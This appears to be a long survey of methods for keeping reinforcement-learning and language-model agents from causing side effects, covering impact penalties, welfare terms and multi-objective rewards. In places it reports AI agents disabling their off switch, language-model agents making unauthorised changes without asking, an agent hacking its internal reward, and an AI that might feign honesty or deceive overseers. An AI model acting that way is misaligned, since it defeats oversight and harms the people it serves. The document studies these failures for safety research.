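Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five grid worlds. Each world had a different behaviour for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. All the agents in the table except the one with no penalty had a perfect model of their world and planned nine steps ahead.

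| Agent | Worlds passed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 of 5 | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 of 5 | Off switch, vase |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | 3 of 5 | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | 4 of 5 | Vase |
| AUP, losses only | 4 of 5 | Off switch |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | 5 of 5 | None |

Each change to the full method brought back at least one failure. The table doesn't show that auxiliary goals are better than reachable states, because the two methods also differed in baseline and in whether they penalised gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopted AUP's choices on both. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error without a model of its world disabled the off switch, because it compared actions only one step ahead and missed most of the effect.

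These worlds have dozens of states, and each contains one side effect for the agent to avoid. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a far harder benchmark, SafeLife. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and can disturb others just by walking near them. The environments have billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread.

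*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for a million steps to learn how much of this reward it could attain, and for the remaining steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells, which the task reward ignored, ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

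| Task | Side effects, relative to an unpenalised agent | Task reward, relative to an unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, one more or less arbitrary auxiliary goal helped. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces how well an agent can achieve most goals, so a penalty based on almost any goal would reflect the damage. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one. Raising the penalty's weight too far made the agent stop moving. They also scored the agents in their training environments, and the penalty could not prevent serious mistakes during training.

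They also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. An agent trained with this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

Relative reachability and AUP began as intuitive penalties that worked well in small tests. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar term from an explicit reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. The method gives the agent an additional reward for being able to complete a possible future task:

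r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = the expected value of γ to the power Nᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended. Before then it is 1 − γ, which the formula uses as the chance that the task ends at any given step. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and in the paper every state is equally likely to be the target. If γ is 0.9 and the robot could put flowers in the vase in five steps, that task has a value of 0.59, which drops to 0 once the vase is broken.

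This version leads to interference, because an agent that expects to be asked for a sandwich later has a reason to stop someone from eating it now. The paper's formal test removes the task reward and keeps only the additional one. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would prevent a one-way change unless the next task was at least 100 times as likely to involve the new state as the old one.

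The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start, and to pay only when both agents have completed the future task:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = the expected value of γ to the power max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

Here s′ is the second agent's state. If the diner would have eaten the sandwich anyway, the second agent can never deliver it, so the task is worth 0 whatever the first agent does. If the second agent needs five steps to reach the flowers and the first needs eight, the value is 0.43. If the first needs only three, the value is 0.59 because the second still needs five, so the first gains nothing by getting ahead. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the method removes the incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness. In that case it also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

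They tested it on the sushi and box worlds, a world with a vase in the agent's path, and two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against the walls. The table shows how many times per run the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Additional reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
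| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collected coins disappear, so the agent must do something irreversible to finish the puzzles. Once it loses the reward for being able to return, it has no reason to spare the boxes. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three coins. A neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle but still left about a third of the side effects.

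### Agents that send email and delete files

An agent built on a language model can send email, move meetings and delete files, and nobody can list all the states it might reach. Recent work still distinguishes reversible from irreversible changes, but applies the distinction to the agent's tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives each tool one of four labels: it computes something, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or makes a change that can't be undone. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it belongs to the last group because the recipients will have read it. The agent has to propose such an action and wait for the user to confirm it.

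Training on examples that followed these rules raised one small model's success from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in the examples. The habit of asking first carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, because the model had linked it to the tools' names rather than to what they did. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls from 0 to 1. A call scores highly if another call can reverse it, lower if another call can only compensate for it at some loss, and 0 if it permanently uses something up. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies every action by how reversible it is, and notes that an agent can always discard information it has read but can only partly undo its actions.

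*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several smaller language models. The penalty adds up how much each score for an action differs from the matching score for a cautious alternative. Its weight rises after a violation and falls after a harmless step, so the designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations instead of a value for λ. In a text adventure game, one setting of the method reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests a penalty on harm to absent parties when AI agents edit shared files as favours to one another. The penalty reduced the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and also reduced the share of tasks in which agents did favours from 77.5%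 to 70.5%.

A designer can also avoid using a baseline by listing the changes that a request permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counts every other change as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage is not allowed to comment on the internal ticket for the same incident. Across 2,211 runs with 11 language models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so current rates may differ.

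Most of the trouble came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding a colleague's email when two had the same subject line. The models had instructions to ask in such cases but acted without asking 38.8% of the time. When the task was unambiguous, only 4.1% of the runs that met its goal included an unauthorised change. The lists record permission rather than harm, and someone has to write one for every task, but they cover reversible changes, which the reachability measures may ignore. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents for both task completion and harm, describes other new benchmarks of this kind. One measures how often an agent completes a request by disrupting a task that was already running.

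### Rudeness that leaves no trace

Many norm violations are easy to reverse. The robot can walk away from the television, leave the chair that everyone keeps free, or give back its place in the queue for snacks. With γ = 1, relative reachability does not penalise these violations. Discounted measures penalise them slightly, but the penalty depends on how long the robot would take to undo the change, not on how much anyone minded. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians. This effect is also reversible, since the pedestrians will dry and the car can still reach every destination it could reach before.

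Norms can also require action, but penalties that use inaction as the baseline don't discourage doing nothing. If the robot has stopped in front of the television, the stepwise baseline is that it keeps standing there, so it could stay until the end of the programme without penalty.

AUP can also penalise welcome changes heavily. Suppose the vase is already broken and the robot could mend it. The three auxiliary values would go from 10, 8 and 0 to 10, 8 and 6. The change is 6 again, but the scale is now only 18, so with λ = 17 the penalty for mending the vase would be 5.67 points, compared with 4.25 for breaking it. Penalising only losses would remove the penalty for mending, but it would also remove AUP's protection for the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

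The standard measures also track what the agent itself can do. A robot that can climb over a box loses no abilities by leaving it in a corridor, even though a resident with a walking frame can no longer get through. A penalty could instead track other people's ability to pursue their goals, but it would need some account of what those goals are.

The agent can also learn the penalty from feedback, as in earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues. People tell the agent which effects they dislike and how much, so the penalty can include a blocked television as well as a broken vase. The designer then has to collect people's judgements again, and those judgements differ between users and cultures. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this problem emerged only after people in Asia had begun to use the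 machines.

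## Rewarding the welfare of others

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had their agent estimate how well other people will be able to do after it finishes and add that estimate to its reward, instead of penalising changes in what the agent itself can do.

### Caring coefficients

When an action ends the agent's task, the agent receives

α₁ × r(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

In the method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent receives α₁ × r(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × F(s′) at the last step of its task and only α₁ × r(s, a, s′) at every earlier step. Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′, γ is the discount rate, and F(s′) measures how well other people can expect to do from then on. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own task and other people count. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ = 0 and ignores its task if α₁ = 0. Alizadeh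 Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could also set α₂ so that the agent deliberately makes others worse off.

The agent calculates F from a set of candidate value functions. Each candidate V gives the return that somebody can expect from each state, and P(V) is the probability of V. The candidates may belong to different people or be different guesses about one person.

| Version | F(s′) | What counts |
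|---|---|---|
| Expected | Σ P(V) × V(s′) | The average over all candidates |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) among candidates with P(V) > 0 | The most pessimistic candidate |
| Harm-only | Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Losses since the starting state s₀, with no credit for improvements |
| Worst-off | The lowest αᵢ × Σ P(Vᵢⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ(s′) over all people i | The person who would fare worst |

In the last version, Vᵢⱼ is the jth candidate for person i, and each person has a coefficient αᵢ in place of α₂. Another version adds up everyone's expected values, again with a coefficient for each person.

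One example shows how the first three versions differ. An agent plays with a doll and must leave it somewhere for the next agent, who could come in at any of several entrances. Under the expected version, the agent leaves the doll close to most of the entrances. Under the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the longest possible walk is shortest. Under the harm-only version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent walk further.

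### The Craft-World experiments

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in Craft-World, a grid in which agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. In the first experiment, a caring agent made its box and left before a second agent arrived. When α₂ was 0, it took the key with it. When α₂ was small and positive, it put the key back before leaving. At larger values, it left the key near the second agent's entrance and carried extra materials to the factory, although the second agent could have fetched them just as easily or more easily. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value of α₂.

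In the second experiment both agents worked at once, and the second followed a fixed routine. The caring agent now received a share of the other's reward at every step:

α₁ × r(s, a, s′) + Σ αᵢ × (the expected reward of person i at this step)

| Caring coefficient | What the caring agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
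| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so a coefficient just over 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the agent also gives up 8 points so that the other can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged. Most of the benefit in this world therefore came from a small coefficient.

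A large coefficient can also harm third parties. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent with a coefficient of 1 for the owner walks around it. An agent with a coefficient of 10 spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to walk around as well.

Another flaw in the first formula is that when other people's prospects are bad, the agent can avoid that part of its reward by never finishing its task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that an optimal agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish, but this is not guaranteed for other rewards.

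### Five residents and a television

The care-home robot needs the second formula, which counts the residents' losses as they happen. The first formula would not help them, because they can see the television again by the time the tray arrives, and their prospects from then on are the same whichever route the robot took.

Suppose each of five residents loses 1 point when the robot blocks the view. With α₁ = 1 and the same coefficient α for every resident, the short route is worth 14 − 5α and the long route is worth 10, so the robot takes the long route if α is above 0.8. With the same losses, this threshold is different under the other versions.

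| What the robot counts | Value of the short route | Coefficient needed to go round |
|---|---|---|
| All five losses | 14 − 5α | Above 0.8 |
| Expected losses, if there is an even chance that all five are asleep | 14 − 2.5α | Above 1.6 |
| The worst case of that chance | 14 − 5α | Above 0.8 |
| Gains and losses, if two of the five enjoy the visit and gain 1 each | 14 − α | Above 4 |
| Only the losses in that case | 14 − 3α | Above 1.33 |
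| Only the worst-off resident, if all five lose 1 and are otherwise equally well off | 14 − α | Above 4 |

With thirty viewers, the coefficient needed would drop to about 0.13 for summed losses but stay at 4 for the worst-off version. The worst-off version also has a case where no coefficient would make the robot go around. If a sixth resident is ill in bed and worse off than any of the viewers, blocking the television doesn't change the lowest value.

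### Envy, guilt and altruism between learning agents

Researchers who train several agents together add similar terms to solve *social dilemmas*, in which each agent does best by acting selfishly but all do badly if everyone is selfish. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games in which five players collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and never grow back in an area the players have stripped. Players can also fine each other.

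The researchers took a model of fairness from behavioural economics. With N players, player i's reward becomes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − E/(N−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − G/(N−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all the other players j. E is the weight on having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and G is the weight on having more, which they compare to guilt. Players seldom pick apples at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

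Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games. Guilt greatly improved cooperation in Cleanup, while envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped a little when all five players had it, but envy helped much more, even when only one player had it. The envious player fined those who took too much soon enough for them to connect the fine with the act. Guilt also gives immediate feedback, whereas the damage from selfish play may take hundreds of steps to appear.

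These terms suit a group of similar players better than a robot among residents. On the short route the robot earns 14 and each resident −1, a gap of 15. On the long route the gap is 10. The robot therefore takes the long route if G is above 0.8, but four of the five points by which the gap shrinks come from its own lower score. With G above 1, it would take the long route even if nobody minded the short one, because lowering its own score would narrow the gap. An envious robot could raise its reward by making a happier resident less happy.

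*Social value orientation*, a measure from social psychology, describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Each agent has a target angle and receives its own reward minus w × |target − θ|, where w is a weight. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with a target of 45° aims for equal rewards, and one with a target of 90° is purely altruistic. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The table shows the average total reward of a group.

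| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Altruists did well as a group, but their rewards were less equal than those of most other populations because a few agents collected most of the apples. The comparison may favour altruists, since McKee and colleagues chose the value of w that worked best for all-altruist populations. Mixed populations showed more varied behaviour, and in Cleanup the most altruistic mixed populations did best of all. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found such variety across several kinds of dilemma. Agents that learned to respond to this variety sometimes did better in situations they had not trained in.

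The angle measures only how rewards are divided. For an agent with a target of 45°, the term is the same when everyone gets 1 as when everyone gets 100, so it gives the agent no incentive to make everyone better off.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt any of these terms. They calculate how much of its reward each agent must give the others for cooperation to be everyone's best choice. For example, if two agents can each give up 1 unit of reward so that the other gains 3, cooperation is rational as long as each keeps less than 75% of its own reward. In some larger groups, agents must share almost everything. This objection matters when the agents have different owners, but a care home that owns its robot can install the term itself.

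### Helping the worst-off and leaving people choices

The philosopher John Rawls argued that an unequal society should give priority to those who benefit least. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) turns this into a reward term. After each action, the agent receives a bonus ξ if the lowest level of well-being in the group has risen, loses ξ if it has fallen, and gets nothing if it is unchanged.

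They tested the idea on groups of four agents that gather berries and can throw them to each other. In one scenario, tall agents could reach only berries in trees and short agents only berries on the ground. In the other, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments produced more than others. Groups of Rawlsian agents had higher total welfare and a fairer distribution than groups that received only the environment's rewards for cooperating, and their worst-off members were better off.

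A weakness of the bonus is that its size doesn't depend on how much the lowest level changes. An agent could in principle lower that level by two units in one step, then raise it by one unit in each of the next two, and gain ξ overall while leaving everyone where they started. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of agents have adopted it, so a shared habit qualifies even if nobody would object to someone breaking it.

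All these terms require the agent to know how well others are doing. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) tried to avoid this requirement by having their agent prefer situations in which another agent can reach more states in future. It might open a door for someone, for example, without knowing where they want to go. This measure is close to the reachability measure used in impact penalties, but applied to the other agent's options.

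A robot built this way would keep the corridor clear for a resident with a walking frame, but it would still walk past the television, because doing so doesn't reduce the number of states the residents can reach. More options are also not always better for people. For example, opening the front door at night for a resident with dementia lets that resident reach more places but could put them in danger.

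### Learning from human sympathy and the wish for approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, treats the human brain as a reinforcement learner whose reward function includes innate social drives (*Social drives 1*; Byrnes, 2025). Understanding how these drives produce compassion might help designers write a similar reward function for a future AI that learns as the brain does. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, likewise argues that neuroscience can help AI researchers decide what signals should drive learning, a question it says they have neglected.

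Byrnes focuses on two of these drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to have people one admires think well of what one is doing. Both also respond to imagined situations, so a person who is alone can feel proud of following a rule. Byrnes suggests leaving out two other drives, which reward the suffering of enemies and picking fights with them.

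Sympathy has drawbacks even in people. They can relieve it by looking away from someone who is suffering, or by coming to see that person as unimportant or less than human. People also tend to give others what they themselves would like. And if an agent cares how people feel, they can manipulate it by exaggerating their feelings.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) says that a powerful AI with sympathy alone might maximise pleasure by putting everyone on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this, because people would disapprove of the drips. Approval Reward also leads people to respect others' wishes and take pride in honesty.

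Byrnes has serious doubts about this plan. An AI might extend sympathy to teddy bears or withhold it from people. An AI that wanted admiration might brainwash its admirers. People may be honest partly because they might be caught, and an AI far more capable than anyone around it would not face that risk. An AI that valued both pleasure and social norms might slowly shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. Byrnes thinks honesty and helpfulness could survive a large imbalance of power, but only in certain designs. Byrnes would rather base an AI's honesty on a dislike of being confused than on pleasing particular people, since an AI can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest.

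In a discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes expressed "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", meaning AI with general human-level abilities. Some readers worried that an AI would find ways to fool the people whose approval it wanted. Others pointed out that approval matters only to an agent that already values the approver's opinion. For example, people rarely let an animal's preferences guide their own behaviour. Another reader objected that the concept is too flexible if it can explain even saving up for a car, and asked what it predicts that other theories do not.

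This last objection is hard to answer without experiments. Byrnes's account of the brain circuits is a hypothesis, and nobody yet has a full model of human emotions to copy. Rewarding an AI for visibly following rules would also be a mistake, since Byrnes expects this to teach it to want to be noticed following them. The reward would instead have to depend on what the AI is thinking about people's feelings, so programmers would need to find those thoughts inside its network and label them.

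*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) shows in a small simulation that an agent can keep doing what a caregiver rewarded after the caregiver leaves. The caregiver rewarded the agent for reaching a green square. Once the caregiver left, an ordinary agent soon stopped going there, but an agent that had learned to predict the caregiver's rewards went on rewarding itself and kept reaching the square. The method also worked when a boulder blocked another player's path and the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping. However, the internal reward is still a proxy, and an agent can hack it. After training on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that raised its internal reward, and it reached the square less often.

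### Knowing what other people value

Nearly all the experiments gave the agents information that a care-home robot would lack. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues supplied the other agent's value function or rewards, and the players in the apple games could see each other's scores. Woodgate and colleagues calculated well-being from an agent's health and its store of berries, and let every agent observe it. These experiments show what an agent does with accurate information about others, but not whether it could get that information from people.

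Small errors in estimating other people's losses can change what the robot does. With a coefficient of 1, it should go round for the five residents, because they would lose 5 points in total. If it estimated each loss at 0.7, the total would be 3.5 and it would cross. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn about others by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they leave the problem open. They also describe earlier work on an "empathic" agent that estimates another's reward by imagining itself in the other's place. This works only if the two want some of the same things. A robot that gets no reward from television would conclude that blocking it does no harm.

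Even if the robot knew each resident's preferences perfectly, it would still need a common scale for them, as max-min training does. Multiplying all of one resident's values by ten leaves that resident's choices unchanged but gives them ten times as much influence on the robot. If a designer put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, a resident who cares only mildly about anything would count as much as one in severe pain. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that suitable coefficients may be hard to find.

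A robot that acts on its own estimate of people's welfare may also override their wishes. Byrnes notes that sympathy pushes people towards slipping antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, and once contributed to the use of lobotomies. A care-home robot might turn off the television at ten because it calculates that the residents would be better off asleep. The harm-only version gives the robot less reason to meddle, since it gets no reward for improvements. But it would still have reason to turn the television off if it expected a late night to leave the residents worse off than they were at the start.

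The robot could also raise its reward by changing what people want. If it persuaded the five residents that television was not worth watching, it could take the short route and score 14 instead of 10. The formulas of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this as long as the value functions stay fixed, because the robot keeps measuring losses by the residents' original standards. But people's tastes also change for good reasons. If the robot updates its estimates to reflect these changes, it again has an incentive to influence what people want.

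### Rules that protect nobody

A welfare term gives the robot no reason to follow a silly rule. If the robot can save two steps by parking in the chair that everyone keeps free, the term subtracts nothing from its reward, and the robot parks there.

The designer could count people's reactions as losses. If five residents each lose 1 when they see the robot in the chair, a coefficient above 0.4 is enough to keep the robot out of it. But the robot would still use the chair at night and leave before breakfast. An approval term that responded to imagined disapproval might prevent this, but the robot would first have to know the norm.

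Counting reactions, such as a resident's annoyance about a chair, also misses a benefit that silly rules may have for a group. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, such rules helped members learn whether others would enforce the important ones.

A welfare term can even reward the robot for breaking a norm. If residents queue for snacks, a robot that puts the worst-off first will serve the hungriest person out of turn. It may be right about who needs the food most, but the residents will see it helping someone jump the queue.

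## Keeping several objectives apart

A robot that serves the hungriest resident out of turn has merged the residents' need for food with the order of the queue, which its designer could have scored separately. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a *vector reward*, a list with one entry for each objective. Its return is also a list, so the designer needs a rule for choosing between lists. *Scalarisation* turns the list into one number, usually with a weighted sum. Other rules rank the objectives by priority or set a minimum for some of them.

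One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and these policies form the *Pareto front*. An agent following a policy on the front can improve on one objective only by doing worse on another.

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) point out that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require weighing several factors that may conflict. A single reward can balance these factors, but designers have to fix the balance before training, and reviewers can't see it afterwards. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) add that an agent with separate rewards can learn about all its objectives at once and adapt quickly when priorities change. If the agent makes a bad decision,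 a reviewer can see what it gave up and what it gained.

### A route that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the care-home robot has a third route, which takes 9 steps and cuts across one corner of the residents' view. The designer records the task return and a norm score as a pair for each trip. The short route gets (14, 0), the long route (10, 1) and the middle route (11, 0.5).

With a weight of w on the norm, the short, long and middle routes are worth 14, 10 + w and 11 + 0.5w. The middle route beats the short one only if w is above 6, and the long one only if w is below 2. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted sum selects the middle route, although other rules do.

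| Rule | Short | Middle | Long | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task + 2 × norm | 14 | 12 | 12 | Short |
| Task + 4 × norm | 14 | 13 | 14 | Short or long |
| Task + 6 × norm | 14 | 14 | 16 | Long |
| Task × norm to the power 0.1 | 0 | 10.3 | 10 | Middle |
| Norm at least 0.5, then the best task return | Ruled out | 11 | 10 | Middle |
| Norm first, task return only to break ties | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Long |

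On a graph of task return against norm score, the middle route lies below the straight line joining the other two. Vamplew and colleagues note that maximizing a weighted sum never finds policies in such concave regions of the Pareto front.

The robot could also toss a coin before each trip and take the short route on heads and the long route on tails. It would average (12, 0.5), which dominates the middle route. But on half its trips it would walk straight past the television. Residents are unlikely to excuse this just because the robot took the long route yesterday, so a threshold for a norm should apply to each trip, not to the average.

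The residents may object to cutting the corner just as much as to a full crossing. If so, the middle route should have a norm score of 0 instead of 0.5, and the designer would have no reason to want it.

### Whether one number is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They say a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

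*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and works out exactly when one reward is enough to express it. The preferences must rank every pair, contain no cycles, and satisfy two other conditions that some rules for norms violate.

*Independence* means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place. A threshold on the average norm score violates this condition. With a minimum of 0.5, the middle route is preferred to the short one, which fails the test. But a half-and-half mixture of the short and long routes averages (12, 0.5), and the same mixture of the middle and long routes averages (10.5, 0.75). Both mixtures pass, and the one with the short route is preferred because its task score is higher.

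*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. "Norm first" breaks this condition. Suppose A is the long route, B is a 12-step version of it that scores (8, 1), and C is the short route. If the gamble includes any chance of C, its average norm score falls below 1, which makes it worse than B. Otherwise the gamble is just A, which is better than B.

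These conditions guarantee a reward that may depend on the agent's whole history. To guarantee a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add the condition that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed discount for that step.

A threshold on each trip avoids this problem. Suppose the robot earns 10 extra points on delivery if the trip's norm score is at least 0.5. The short, middle and long routes are then worth 14, 21 and 20 points, and the coin toss averages 17. A robot maximizing this single reward takes the middle route rather than tossing the coin, as long as its state records whether it has blocked the view. Silver and colleagues are therefore right that a single reward can express more than its critics sometimes suggest. But this reward is not a weighted sum of the two scores, and the designer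 could write it only after deciding what the threshold should be.

The stronger case for separate objectives is practical. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect the unfamiliar trade-off and ask a person for guidance or shut down safely. If there was no time for either, it could later report the trade-off it had made so that it could be reviewed. They acknowledge that a superintelligent system might still deceive the people overseeing it.

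### One reward for each demonstrator

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns the separate rewards from demonstrations. For each demonstrator, it trains one network to imitate the person and another to distinguish the imitation from the person's actual demonstrations. The second network supplies a reward for behaving like that demonstrator. *MORAL* can also include a hand-written reward for the task.

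The program then learns how much each reward should count. It starts with a broad range of non-negative weights, all equally likely, and trains the agent on their average. At intervals, a judge compares two of the agent's recent trajectories and picks the better one. The program uses the Bradley–Terry formula to update the probabilities of the weights after each choice, and training continues with the new average. To learn quickly, it selects pairs for which either choice would rule out many of the remaining weights.

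In one test, an agent shared a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The written reward depended on time spent at the extinguisher and not on the people. A second reward came from 50 simulated demonstrations of rescuing them. A simulated judge always preferred the trajectory that saved more people, and considered firefighting only to break ties.

After 25 comparisons, the MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.08 for fighting the fire. An agent trained with the method of Christiano and colleagues needed 1,000 comparisons to save 5.62 people, and scored only 12.32 on the fire. The test favoured MORAL because it also had the written reward and the demonstrations. Still, the result shows that a weighted sum can come close to a "people first" rule when the available policies allow it.

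A larger test had 12 places to deliver packages, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases to avoid, and the agent had only 50 steps. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues varied the judge's priorities and obtained policies that mostly matched the requested balance between delivering, helping and cleaning. The delivery reward included no penalty for breaking vases, and the agent broke more of them when that reward had more weight.

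Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and had the judge prefer whichever trajectory broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both learned rewards discouraged breaking them and no combination of non-negative weights could reverse that. A norm that every demonstrator follows can therefore persist even when the judge prefers violations, provided that no other reward in the mixture works against it.

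MORAL relies on a single judge to resolve disagreements between demonstrators, and all the feedback in these tests was simulated. When 10% of the answers were random, the policies matched the intended priorities much less closely. The method is also limited to weighted sums, so in the common room it could not settle on the middle route even if the judge chose that route every time.

### Making the norm's weight large enough

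A designer who wants the norm to come first may not need a special rule. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) look for a weight on the ethical reward that makes the ethical policy the best one for an ordinary agent to learn, an approach called *ethical embedding*. In the common room, any weight above 4 makes the robot take the long route.

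A weight that the designer calculated for one room may be too small in another. Suppose furniture behind the chairs lengthens the long route to 20 steps, so that its task return drops to 0. The robot then takes the middle route at any weight between 6 and 22, and goes all the way round only if the weight is above 22.

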